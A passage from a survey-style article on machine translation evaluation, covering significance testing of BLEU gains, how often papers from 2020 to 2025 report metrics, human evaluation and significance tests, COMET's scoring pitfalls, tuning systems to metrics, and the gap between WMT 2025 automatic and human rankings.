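The data therefore don't fully support the claim about bad deployment decisions. The 203 reversed pairs show that BLEU can score the worse of two systems more than a point higher, so a company that filters candidates by BLEU probably rejects some good ones. It is unknown how many Microsoft rejected this way, or whether any would have been worth deploying.

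### The dispute at WMT 2021

Researchers at WMT debated the value of significance testing in November 2021. According to Libovický's notes, Kenneth Heafield called bootstrap tests misleading because they measure only the variation between test sentences, not the randomness of training. He added that every difference would be significant on a large enough test set.

The objection about training is correct, as Kocmi and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper, and an example had appeared the year before. The blog post *Statistical significance testing* describes a paired bootstrap test on two systems that differed only in their random seed. One was better with p = 0.03, so a researcher who had also changed the architecture could have attributed the significant gain to that change. A low p-value therefore doesn't rule out a gain that comes only from the seed, though a single pair of systems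 can't show how often this happens.

Heafield's point about large test sets holds because the smallest significant difference shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sentences. The earlier estimate for English–German, 0.75 BLEU on 2,000 sentences, would fall to about 0.24 on 20,000 sentences and 0.08 on 200,000. Few readers would notice a difference that small, and two training runs of the same system could easily differ by more.

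Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, later demonstrated the effect on three pairs of WMT 2023 systems. They drew 50 test sets at each of several sizes and scored the systems on them with a trained metric. As the test sets grew, the average score difference hardly changed, but the p-values kept falling. A larger test set would not systematically lower the p-value if two systems were exactly equal, but different systems are almost never exactly equal.

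Tom Kocmi replied to Heafield with the Microsoft results, which showed that significance tests on automatic metrics help predict whether people will consider one system better. This is a good answer for a company choosing between two trained systems, because its users don't care whether the better one owes its advantage to a new method or a lucky seed. Heafield's objection still applies to a research paper's claim about a method, since the Microsoft data don't separate the two causes. The Microsoft test sets also averaged only about 1,000 sentences, so they can't show whether significance tests remain useful on very large ones.

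Libovický's notes include a reply to Kocmi's argument: treating every difference as real is a very weak baseline, and a simple rule, such as ignoring small gains, might work as well as the bootstrap. The 2021 paper did not test such a rule, which would probably have done fairly well on test sets of similar size. But no single cut-off suits every comparison, while the bootstrap adjusts automatically to each test set and pair of systems.

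In the 2022 lecture slides, Kocmi was more cautious, describing significance tests as one source of information and warning about small differences. One example compares an old and a new architecture in 18 translation directions. For English–Slovak, the new architecture was significantly better on chrF, by 0.4 points, and significantly worse on COMET, by 3.0. A researcher who tested only one of these metrics would have found a statistically significant difference, but which architecture came out better would have depended on the metric.

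### How often people agree with a gain of a given size

An overall accuracy of about 75% combines tiny BLEU differences with huge ones, so it tells a reader little about a particular paper. In the 2024 study, Kocmi and colleagues therefore estimated how often people prefer the higher-scoring system for each size of gain. They used an enlarged Microsoft collection with 6,530 pairs. For each BLEU difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and calculated the accuracy. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results:

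agreement = a / (1 + exp(−b × gain))

Here a is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and b determines how quickly it reaches that level. The table gives some of the resulting estimates. COMET-22, a newer version of COMET, is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agreement with human judges | BLEU gain | COMET-22 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.56 |
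| 85% | 3.35 | 0.71 |
| 90% | never | 0.94 |

The half-point gain in the invented paper would correspond to just under 55% agreement, barely better than chance. The table implies that a is about 0.88 and b about 1 for BLEU, so no gain, however large, would bring the estimate above about 88%. The curve probably understates agreement for very small gains, because it gives 44% for a gain of zero, where two systems with equal scores should give 50%.

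The estimates also average over different kinds of comparison. Human judges agreed with a two-point BLEU gain about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems came from different teams. This supports the 2006 critics' view that BLEU is suitable mainly for comparing similar systems. Kocmi and colleagues advised researchers never to use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems.

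The 90% figure is encouraging for ordinary papers, which mostly compare related systems. But Microsoft's developers had usually selected their new versions by BLEU before anyone rated them, so the figure mainly describes BLEU gains. Their candidates may also have been better than the average research idea. Human raters will probably agree with a two-point gain less often if a laboratory tried many useless changes and reported the one with the highest score.

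BLEU has also become less accurate on newer systems. It agreed with human judges on 73.9% of the Microsoft pairs from 2019 to 2021, but on only 61.3% of those from 2022 and 2023. Agreement for an older version of COMET fell from 82.9% to 73.2%. Part of these declines may have other causes, since Microsoft had added new kinds of text and changed its rating method, and the newer systems may have been closer in quality.

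### Statistical significance and a difference that people notice

Researchers often call a gain of about two BLEU points "significant" without saying whether they mean the BLEU scores or the quality of the translations. *Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) suggests that this custom may come from a 2004 experiment by Koehn, who concluded that 300 sentences are enough to reliably detect a true difference of at least two or three BLEU points. His conclusion concerned only BLEU scores, not human judgements.

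Lo and colleagues calculated how likely human scores are to differ significantly between two systems with a given BLEU difference. They used direct assessment scores from WMT 2019 to 2022 and kept only pairs of systems with at least 250 rated sentences in common. They ran a t-test on the human scores for each pair, then fitted a curve that could not fall as the BLEU difference grew.

| BLEU difference | Probability of a significant difference in human ratings |
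|---|---|
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 91% |

An analysis of the WMT 2024 data used the same approach for three language pairs, with MQM annotations by professional translators. It also calculated how large a BLEU difference has to be before a bootstrap test is likely to find it significant. In both calculations, "likely" means a probability of 80%.

| Direction | Difference for a likely significant result on BLEU | Difference for a likely significant result in human evaluation |
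|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.97 | 5.4 |
| English–Spanish | 0.93 | 11 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.89 | 1.4 |

A gain of one BLEU point would be enough to rule out chance in the choice of test sentences for all three language pairs. But for English–Spanish, a reader would need a gain of 11 points to expect professional translators to find a clear difference. The thresholds for BLEU significance are nearly the same for all three pairs because they depend mainly on the test set and on how BLEU works. The human thresholds also depend on how closely BLEU tracks translation quality in each language and on which systems took part.

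This makes the human thresholds much less certain. When the analysts left out one system at a time and used the others to predict its results, the share of correct predictions of a significant human difference ranged from 67% to 100% for English–German. For English–Spanish it ranged from 0% to 100%, so the threshold of 11 shows little more than that BLEU predicted human judgments poorly for that pair. COMET-22 was more consistent, with human thresholds of 1.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

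The BLEU difference needed for a significant result in human evaluation also depends on the evaluation method and the type of text. Lo and colleagues found that an 80% chance of a significant result required a difference of 5.5 BLEU with direct assessment, but 12.9 with MQM. In the 2022 data, the threshold was 10 for news and 23 for online shopping texts. More ratings per system would lower all these thresholds, since a larger human evaluation can detect smaller differences, just as a larger test set can with BLEU.

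A significant difference in human scores does not always mean that people prefer the system with the higher BLEU score. Kocmi and colleagues pointed out that Lo and colleagues counted any significant human difference, even one in favour of the other system. That is why a two-point BLEU gain can have a 56% chance of a significant human difference in one study and 77% agreement with human preferences in another. The 77% counts every preference for the system with the higher BLEU score, however slight, and comes from different data.

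Kocmi and colleagues recommend that papers report the estimated agreement for each gain along with a significance test. They also warn reviewers not to reject a paper because the estimate is low.

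## 2020 to 2025: Later counts of what papers report

By the end of 2021, published work had shown how often BLEU gains mislead, and Marie and colleagues had recommended what papers should do about it. Three groups have since counted what translation papers report, covering 2020 to 2023, 2020 to 2025, and 2025 alone. BLEU remained by far the most common metric, and COMET became the second most common. Human evaluation probably became more common than in 2020, but most papers still lacked it. The counts include very little about significance tests.

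### BLEU in 345 papers from 2020 to 2023

Cavalin and colleagues argue that researchers should calculate BLEU by averaging sentence scores. To find out how many already did, they searched the titles of ACL and EMNLP papers for words such as "translation", "MT" and "BLEU", checked the results by hand, and kept 345 papers that evaluated translation systems.

| Metric | Papers using it, out of 345 |
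|---|---|
| BLEU | 341 |
| COMET | 36 |
| chrF | 30 |
| METEOR | 17 |
| BERTScore | 15 |
| TER | 15 |
| BLEURT | 10 |
| Others | 23 |

BLEU's share, 98.8%, is the same as in the survey of 2010 to 2020. COMET appeared in only one paper in ten, partly because it was new. Its developers presented it at EMNLP in 2020, so few authors could have used it in that year's papers.

These figures don't show how many papers used BLEU as their only metric, because one paper can appear in several rows. The rows for other metrics add up to 146 uses. If each use was in a different paper, 199 papers (58%) used BLEU alone. If many of the uses were in the same papers, the share could be as high as 90%. In the earlier survey, at least 82% of papers from 2019 and 2020 used BLEU alone, so reliance on a single metric may have fallen considerably or not at all.

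Only ten papers stated how their authors had combined the sentences into one score. For the rest, Cavalin and colleagues looked for the name of a scoring tool and assumed that the authors had used its default method. They found SacreBLEU mentioned in 183 papers and Moses in 36. In 122 papers, more than a third of those that used BLEU, they could not tell how the authors had calculated the score. Post had found similar gaps in four of seven influential papers published up to 2017. SacreBLEU had clearly spread by 2023, but readers of many papers still could not judge whether the scores were comparable with those in other papers.

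### Language models as readers

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 14,171 main-conference papers from 2020 to 2025 at ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and INLG, a smaller conference on text generation.

Three models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper:

1. Does it deal with text generation?
2. Does it use automatic metrics to evaluate the output?
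3. Does a language model judge the output?
4. Do people judge it?

When a model answered "yes" to a question about evaluation, it also had to extract details, such as a supporting quotation and the names of the metrics. Yang and colleagues took the majority answer, and a fourth model checked it against the full paper. They then removed tasks whose output a computer can verify, such as writing program code, and kept the 30 most common of the rest. This left 3,334 papers, about 850 of them on translation.

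To test the models, 11 researchers annotated 110 of the papers that the models had classified as text generation. Two people read each paper, and a third settled disagreements. On the question about human evaluation, the models' final answer matched the researchers' in 90% of cases, while the two readers agreed with each other in 92%.

The models' mistakes were nearly all false positives. They found every human evaluation in the sample, but a quarter of the papers they marked as having one did not meet the researchers' standard. The researchers judged that most of these papers were not about text generation, and the later filtering removed many such papers. When people and models agreed that a paper was about text generation, they also agreed about human evaluation 96% of the time.

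By this method, 26% of the translation papers included human evaluation. If the remaining 4% of disagreements are all false positives, and translation papers resemble the others, the true rate is about 22%.

Yang and colleagues estimated how a paper's subject affects its chance of including human evaluation, allowing for its year, its conference and whether it used a language model as a judge. Translation papers were 0.49 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers on other tasks (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.56). The ratio was 0.51 for question answering and slightly above 1 for summarization and dialogue.

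Papers on summarization include human evaluation more often than papers on translation and question answering. Differences in how much researchers trust their metrics may help explain this, though the regression did not measure trust. The reference answers in translation and question answering test sets make automatic scoring easy, but they may explain less of the difference because summarization often has reference texts too.

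Yang and colleagues found BLEU in 81.5% of the translation papers and in 87.4% of those that dealt only with translation. COMET was the fourth most common metric in 2021 and has been second since 2022. It appeared in 151 of the translation papers over the six years, or at least 18%.

Few papers explained what they expected a metric to measure. Two annotators read 50 randomly chosen text-generation papers, not all about translation, and looked for statements such as "we use this metric to measure fluency". They agreed that only 12% of the mentions of BLEU came with one. The stated qualities varied, and included coherence, relevance and how much of the content was preserved. Readers usually can't tell from a paper whether a BLEU gain means more accurate or more fluent translation.

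### Human evaluation in 2025

Zouhar and Kocmi made the most recent count, which is also the smallest. They classified by hand the 108 papers published in 2025 at NAACL, ACL and EMNLP with "translation" or "MT" in the title.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Included human evaluation, even on a small scale | 26 |
| Lacked it | 55 |
| Did not need it | 27 |

The last group includes surveys, papers about evaluation metrics, and papers on "translation" in another sense, such as turning questions into database queries. Of the remaining papers, 32% had human evaluation and 68% did not. The study's introduction gives the total as 82 papers, but the two categories add up to 81. The published 68% also fits 81, since the 55 papers without human evaluation would be 67% of 82.

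Some of the 55 papers may have needed human evaluation less than others. One, for example, uses translation as a step towards extracting information from texts in other languages, so translation quality may matter less than the accuracy of the extracted facts. Zouhar and Kocmi stress that they are not criticising individual papers.

Of the 26 evaluations, nine used direct assessment (DA), MQM or error span annotation (ESA). Others asked people which of two translations they preferred, whether they would share a translation, or how well translated song lyrics could be sung. Such questions can suit a paper's purpose, but Zouhar and Kocmi found that authors often invented their own procedure or did not describe it, so nobody else could repeat the evaluation.

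### Comparing the counts

The table sets the three counts beside the survey of 769 papers.

| | Marie and colleagues | Cavalin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Zouhar and Kocmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2010–2020 | 2020–2023 | 2020–2025 | 2025 |
| Translation papers | 769 | 345 | about 850 | 81, after exclusions |
| Conferences | ACL, NAACL, EACL, AACL, EMNLP, CoNLL | ACL, EMNLP | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, INLG | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, with Findings |
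| Readers | People | People | Language models, with human checks | People |
| BLEU | 98.8% | 98.8% | 81.5% | Not counted |
| COMET | No figure | 10.4% | At least 18% | Not counted |
| Human evaluation | Less than 10%, according to later summaries | Not counted | 26% | 32% |
| Significance test | 65% in 2011, less than 30% in the last years | At least 12% | Not counted | Not counted |

The percentages in each row come from sets of papers selected in different ways, so a difference between them may not mean that reporting changed. Marie and colleagues kept only papers that compared the translation quality of at least two systems, and Cavalin and colleagues kept only papers that evaluated translation systems. The count made with language models included any paper that had translation among its tasks. A paper that tests a general language model on ten tasks may report a different metric for translation,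 or only an overall score, which could explain some of BLEU's apparent fall from 98.8% to 81.5%.

The 87.4% for papers about translation alone is a fairer comparison, and some of the remaining gap could be a real decline. If BLEU's share in these papers was still 98.8% from 2020 to 2023, and 40% of them date from 2024 and 2025, its share in those last two years would be about 70%. The gap could also come from differences in how the groups selected papers, or from metrics the models missed.

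The counts also cover different conferences. Zouhar and Kocmi included Findings, while Yang and colleagues left it out. Findings is a companion series for papers that reviewers consider sound but that do not make the main programme. Findings papers may include human evaluation more or less often than main-conference papers, and the published totals don't separate the two groups.

Differences in definition affect the counts of human evaluation most. The survey of 769 papers did not count a check of only one kind of error as human evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi included studies of terminology and of invented content in translations, and Yang and colleagues asked only whether people had evaluated the output. Judging by the short descriptions in Zouhar and Kocmi's list, about five of the 26 evaluations concerned something other than overall translation quality. Without those five, the rate for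 2025 falls from 32% to 26%.

Even this lower rate is well above the earlier ones. At most 17.9% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 included human evaluation, and the real figure was probably much lower. With only 81 papers in the sample, the 95% confidence interval around 26% runs from about 16% to 35%. This range overlaps slightly with the 17.9% ceiling but not with the figure of less than 10%. The rate has therefore probably risen since 2020, though it is uncertain by how much.

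Yang and colleagues' average of 26% for the whole period also suggests that human evaluation became more common after 2020. Their papers from 2020 overlap with the last year of the older survey. If human evaluation was still rare that year, later papers must have used it more often to raise the average that high, unless the language models were much more likely than human readers to classify a paper as including it.

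Across text generation as a whole, by contrast, the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% in Yang and colleagues' analysis, while the share using language models as judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Such judges remained rare in translation papers until 2025. Papers that used language models as judges were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation, with the other factors held constant, so the models do not seem to have simply replaced people.

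### The missing count of significance tests

None of the three groups set out to count significance tests. Yang and colleagues' four questions did not cover them, and Zouhar and Kocmi classified papers only by human evaluation.

Cavalin and colleagues mention in passing that at least 40 papers used bootstrap resampling tests to compare systems. They put this at about 20% of the papers that had probably pooled the counts in the usual way. It is 12% of all 345 papers.

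The 12% is a minimum. It excludes any tests in the 122 papers whose BLEU method was unclear, and it counts only bootstrap tests, not alternatives such as approximate randomization. If the unclear papers ran bootstrap tests as often as the rest, the total would be about 64 papers, or 19%.

*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* reports that less than 30% of papers tested significance in the last years of the older survey. The newer figure is lower, but an incomplete count could explain this as easily as a further decline. A full recovery is still unlikely, because a return to the 65% of 2011 would mean that about 224 of the 345 papers tested significance and that Cavalin and colleagues missed more than 180 of them. None of the three counts gives a figure for 2024 or 2025.

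This gap matters because adding COMET or a small human evaluation to a paper doesn't make up for a missing test.

### Reasons for leaving out human evaluation

Many authors in the 2025 count acknowledged in their limitations sections that they had not done human evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi suggest several reasons: the cost, the difficulty of finding people who know both languages, the work of setting up an annotation tool, and too much trust in automatic metrics. Both are experienced researchers, but they did not ask the papers' authors for their reasons.

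Their list of papers suggests that limited access to annotators only partly explains why human evaluation is missing. A paper on Manchu, a nearly extinct language, included direct assessment, while one on financial terms in European languages had no human evaluation. Bilingual annotators with financial expertise exist, though they may be expensive.

Zouhar and Kocmi blame much of the lack of human evaluation on hard-to-use tools, an obstacle that their own software removes. Two of the five researchers in their experiment failed to get a tool running, and such a failure could well end a study. But for researchers who succeed, easier software saves only minutes, while annotators need hours to rate two systems, so it is unlikely on its own to bring human evaluation into most papers.

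Authors have other reasons to keep BLEU as their main metric. Besides comparability with earlier work and the familiarity of BLEU differences, Lo and colleagues mention pressure from reviewers and the convenience of existing tools. Yang and colleagues add that most standard data sets provide a single reference for each text, which makes counting matching words fast and easy. Many languages also have no good alternative to BLEU. Cavalin and colleagues point out that trained metrics cover roughly a hundred of the world's about 7,000 languages.

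### What conferences ask of authors

Conference organisers can influence these habits, for example by requiring authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examined the checklists from 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The main groups of related questions cover computing efficiency, model settings, and the data, including which languages it contains. The answers help other researchers repeat an experiment, but authors can truthfully answer "yes" to every question of this kind without having tested whether a BLEU difference is due to chance.

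EMNLP adopted a stricter rule in 2022, requiring every paper to include a section on its limitations. *What Limits Us?* (2026) checked how many papers at ACL and EMNLP complied. An automatic search flagged 136 of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule up to 2025 as lacking the section. The researchers read these papers and found that 41 did have the section, 50 discussed their limitations elsewhere, and 45, or 0.3% of all the papers, did not discuss them at all.

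At the first conference under the new rule, 97.8% of papers had the required section, so organisers can quickly get nearly every author to address a topic. However, authors can satisfy the rule by writing that they did no human evaluation, as many translation researchers did in 2025. This warns readers but adds no evidence that the new system is better. A required statement about significance tests would probably spread just as fast, and some authors would use it to say that they had run none.

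Yang and colleagues end their recent study with a checklist of six questions for authors, none of which is about statistical significance. Significance testing was the second of Marie and colleagues' four rules in 2021. The checklist covers, for example, whether authors have included a metric that scores meaning, named the quality that each metric should measure, and compared a language model's judgements with people's.

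## 2020 to 2026: Trained metrics join BLEU and inherit its reporting problems

COMET has been the second most common metric in translation papers since 2022. It agrees with human judges more often than BLEU does, but a COMET score depends on software and settings that many papers don't report. Developers also tune their systems to score well on COMET and similar metrics, which can raise a system's scores while its translations stay the same or get worse.

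### How COMET produces a score

BLEU is a formula, while COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. For each segment, usually a sentence, the network receives the source text, the system's output and the reference. A multilingual language model turns these texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A final layer calculates a single score from the embeddings.

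Developers train the network on translations that people rated at WMT in earlier years, mostly by direct assessment. Training adjusts the network to make this error as small as possible:

training error = sum over all rated translations of (COMET score − human score)²

A system's COMET score is the average of its scores on all segments in the test set. COMET-22, a widely used version, produces scores from 0 to 1, which researchers often multiply by 100. Another version, CometKiwi, works without a reference.

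COMET can recognise paraphrases because it compares embeddings instead of words, but how it scores unfamiliar text depends on what it learned from the ratings.

### The advice to stop using BLEU

The subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) begins "Stop Using BLEU". The paper compared automatic metrics with new MQM annotations for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English, covering news, social media, online shopping and customer conversations. It ranked the metrics in 201 ways, for example by language, type of text, and whether the metric scored whole systems or single segments. Pairwise accuracy on whole systems made up 25% of the final result. The table shows some of the average ranks, where lower is better.

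| Metric | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | Trained | 1.20 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 1.32 |
| BLEURT-20 | Trained | 1.91 |
| COMET-20 | Trained | 2.36 |
| BERTScore | Compares embeddings | 3.88 |
| chrF | String-based | 4.70 |
| BLEU | String-based | 5.31 |

BLEU ranked last among the 13 metrics that use a reference translation. The trained metrics kept their advantage across all four types of text. They also did better on "challenge sets", which test whether a metric scores a correct translation above one with a deliberate error.

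The ranking depends partly on how the organisers combined the results. A year earlier they had used only pairwise accuracy, and the top group of eight metrics included chrF but not COMET. They changed the method because three language pairs provide too few pairs of systems to tell good metrics apart. The larger Microsoft collection avoids this problem, and COMET's pairwise accuracy there was also well above BLEU's. The case against BLEU as the main metric is therefore strong for languages with plenty of training data. The 2022 results provide little evidence about other languages.

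### One set of translations, several COMET scores

Post showed in 2018 that the BLEU score of a single output could vary by up to 1.8 points. Zouhar and colleagues looked for similar problems with COMET. They used two versions of the COMET software to run the same COMET-22 model on the output of one online system from WMT 2023.

| Direction | Software version 1.1.2 | Software version 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
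| English–German | 79.6 | 83.7 |
| English–Chinese | 91.1 | 86.2 |
| German–English | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| Chinese–English | 79.5 | 80.3 |

With a different version of the software, the English–German score for the same translations rose by 4.1 points and the English–Chinese score fell by 4.9. In the Microsoft data, a COMET-22 gain of 0.94 points corresponded to 90% agreement with human judges. A researcher who compared a new score with one copied from a team using the old version could therefore report an apparently decisive improvement from identical translations. This mistake is easy to make because the old version is installed by default on computers with the outdated Python 3.7.

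Numerical precision matters less, except at 8 bits. Storing the network's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 left the scores unchanged to three digits. An experimental 8-bit version, which the standard software does not offer, raised the average English–German score from 82.2 to 85.2. It also lowered pairwise accuracy from 88.5% to 38.5%, which is worse than guessing.

COMET also gives points to output that is worthless to a reader. A file of empty lines scored between 33.5 and 39.2, depending on the direction. In Chinese–English, five of the system's 1,977 real translations scored lower than an empty line would have. For English–Ukrainian, the system's Ukrainian output scored 83.2 and its Russian output scored 80.7, so a system that sometimes answers in the wrong language would lose few points. Wrong-language output has become a bigger risk now that many translation systems are general language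 models.

A metric's training data also affects its scores. When Zouhar and colleagues trained a COMET model without the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings, the average score for the same German test translations rose from 77.0 to 79.0. WMT's human ratings also differ widely between language pairs, so COMET learns a different range for each. An 80 in one language is therefore not comparable with an 80 in another, and an average over many languages can hide a large loss in one of them. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that papers also report the number of languages in which each system wins.

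When a test set has several reference translations, papers also need to explain how they used them with COMET, which accepts only one. Researchers have taken the highest score, averaged the scores, or combined six runs with the texts in different positions. None of these methods was consistently best. In one set of Chinese–English comparisons, the six-run method raised pairwise accuracy from 71.7% to 88.3%. In English–Chinese, it made no difference, while taking the highest score lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 86.7%.

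#### Missing details and sacreCOMET

Some papers report COMET scores without naming the model, so readers cannot tell which one was used. Zouhar and colleagues found this in 50 (12%) of the 417 papers they searched from 2021 to 2024. Their count covers only the model's name, and the share of papers that omit the software version could be much higher.

To make reporting easier, Zouhar and colleagues released sacreCOMET, which finds the right citation for a model and prints a signature such as `Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|unite-mup`. The four fields give the Python version, the COMET software version, the numerical precision and the model. Unlike SacreBLEU, sacreCOMET does not calculate the score or supply the test set. Its signature would reveal the software mismatch in the table above, but it doesn't record which references the authors used or how they treated empty output. Zouhar and colleagues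 recommend scoring empty lines and text in the wrong language as zero before averaging.

As with BLEU, a paired significance test still requires the earlier system's translations, even if a copied score comes with a signature.

### Tuning a system to the metric

Developers used BLEU to choose settings for statistical systems, and they now use trained metrics in similar ways. Some filter training data with COMET or use its scores as a reward during training. Others leave the system unchanged and use the metric to choose among its possible translations.

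A common way to choose is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system generates many candidate translations of a sentence, and the program treats each candidate in turn as the output and the others as if they were references:

value of a candidate = average metric score against the other candidates

The program keeps the candidate with the highest value. A simpler method, reranking, scores each candidate with a metric that needs no reference.

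Choosing the candidate with the highest score favours good translations, but also ones that the metric overrates. Suppose one candidate deserves 80 points but scores 79, while another deserves 78 but scores 81. The program picks the second, which raises the score by two points but lowers the quality by two. Having hundreds of candidates per sentence creates many chances for such errors. If the authors then evaluate the system with the same metric, these errors count as progress. A significance test cannot reveal the problem, because the higher score would reappear on other sentences.

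Switching to another trained metric helps only if the two metrics' errors differ, and many of these metrics were trained on the same WMT ratings. In an extreme case that Zouhar and colleagues cite, Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a system optimised for COMET can produce "universal translations", which score well regardless of the source sentence.

To test MBR decoding, the WMT22 organisers generated 256 candidates per sentence from one ordinary system and used different metrics to choose among them. Human annotators then evaluated the chosen translations. The table gives the average MQM error points per segment, where lower is better.

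| Metric used to choose | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.96 | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| COMET-20 | 1.08 | 2.10 | 2.87 |
| BLEURT-20 | 1.11 | – | 2.51 |

Choosing translations by BLEU led to fewer errors than choosing them by COMET in two of the three directions. Some of these gaps are small and may be due to chance. Still, COMET-20's large advantage over BLEU in comparing finished systems did not carry over to choosing translations.

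Tuning to a metric can also produce real improvements. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a multilingual system with a reference-free metric in place of human preferences. Its developers confirmed the gains with both automatic scores and human evaluation. Without human evaluation, readers can't tell how much of a gain is real.

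### The automatic and human rankings of WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 general translation task tested this problem on a large scale, because the organisers published an automatic ranking, AutoRank, before the human one. AutoRank appeared in August in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). For most languages it combined five scores. Three came from trained metrics, of which MetricX and XCOMET use a reference translation and CometKiwi does not. The other two came from GPT-4.1 and Command A, large language models prompted to mark errors and score each translation.

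The organisers first put each metric on a common scale:

scaled score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

The organisers averaged the scaled scores, then rescaled the averages so that the best system received 1 and the worst received a score equal to the number of systems. Because the lower limit is the 25th percentile rather than the worst score, one terrible system cannot shrink the differences between the others. The organisers warned that AutoRank might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding and that the human results would replace it.

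The 7-billion-parameter system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank for every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human annotators preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. The table compares the two systems' human scores in seven directions. A rank is shown as a range where differences were not significant, and the human translation counts as an entry in the ranking.

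| Direction | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

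Other systems also ranked differently under human evaluation. In2x, which used MBR decoding, had an AutoRank of 2.3 for English–Japanese but a human rank between 9 and 16. Anthropic's Claude 4 rose from an AutoRank of 8.7 to a human rank between 3 and 5 for English–Russian.

The organisers suggested that Shy-hunyuan-MT fell because its developers had trained it with a larger version of XCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards. They noted similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that human evaluation should remain "the final arbiter of translation quality". The automatic ranking still had some value, since Shy-hunyuan-MT remained the best system in 10 language pairs in the category for open models of up to 20 billion parameters.

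#### One model with and without tuning

Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of tuning. Cohere's Command A and CommandA-WMT, an entry based on it, allow a closer comparison. The organisers ran Command A with a general prompt, while CommandA-WMT added training on preferred translations, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. Annotators gave both systems ESA scores in seven directions. The table leaves out English–Maasai, where almost all the translations were unusable.

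| Direction | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

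The adapted version had a better AutoRank in all six directions, so a paper that reported only automatic scores would have shown six improvements. Its human score was higher in four directions and lower in two, and the size of the AutoRank gain poorly predicted the change in human score. The largest AutoRank gain, in English–Italian, came with an increase of only 2.3 points in the human score, while a similar gain in English–Egyptian Arabic came with a loss of 39 points.

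#### The failure in Egyptian Arabic

Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the required Egyptian dialect, and the annotators penalised this heavily. CometKiwi, which receives no information about the target language, gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 65.8 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1 53.4. The annotators gave them 3.2 and 77.0.

GPT-4.1, used as a judge, did receive the name of the target language. It ranked these two systems correctly, giving Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0 and its own translations 84.1. But that 9-point gap is small given that people found GPT-4.1's translations useful and Shy-hunyuan-MT's nearly worthless.

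In the published scores, 150 pairs of the 18 systems that people rated for Egyptian Arabic had different human scores. The combined ranking, AutoRank, agreed with the human order in only 60 of those pairs, or 40%. By the same calculation, it agreed in about 80% of the English–Czech pairs. Combining five metrics helps little when most of them miss the same error.

AutoRank also helped determine which systems received human evaluation. The organisers could evaluate only about 18 per language pair, so they took the eight best smaller open systems and filled the remaining places in AutoRank order. In Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT ranked 22nd of 37 in the preliminary ranking and was included only because of the quota for smaller systems. The annotators rated it sixth among the machine translations. Some of the excluded systems may have been better than many of those evaluated.

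#### Whether a metric can replace a human judge

Human ratings are also flawed, and a metric can be more accurate than a careless rater. In 2022, Freitag and colleagues collected new MQM annotations because they considered WMT's direct assessment scores less accurate than some of the metrics. In 2025, scores from annotators who rated the same English–Chinese segments had a correlation of only 0.23. Some English–Serbian annotators marked every word as wrong because the text was in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, yet their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90.

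Agreement with human ratings is an incomplete test of whether a metric can replace people. Using more raters and more segments reduces the effect of one rater being harsh or another being distracted. A metric that overrates a certain kind of translation will do so in every segment, so a larger test set only makes the wrong result more statistically significant. Developers can also run a metric millions of times during training and adapt their system to its mistakes, which they can't do with a panel of translators.

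### Reasons to keep string-based metrics

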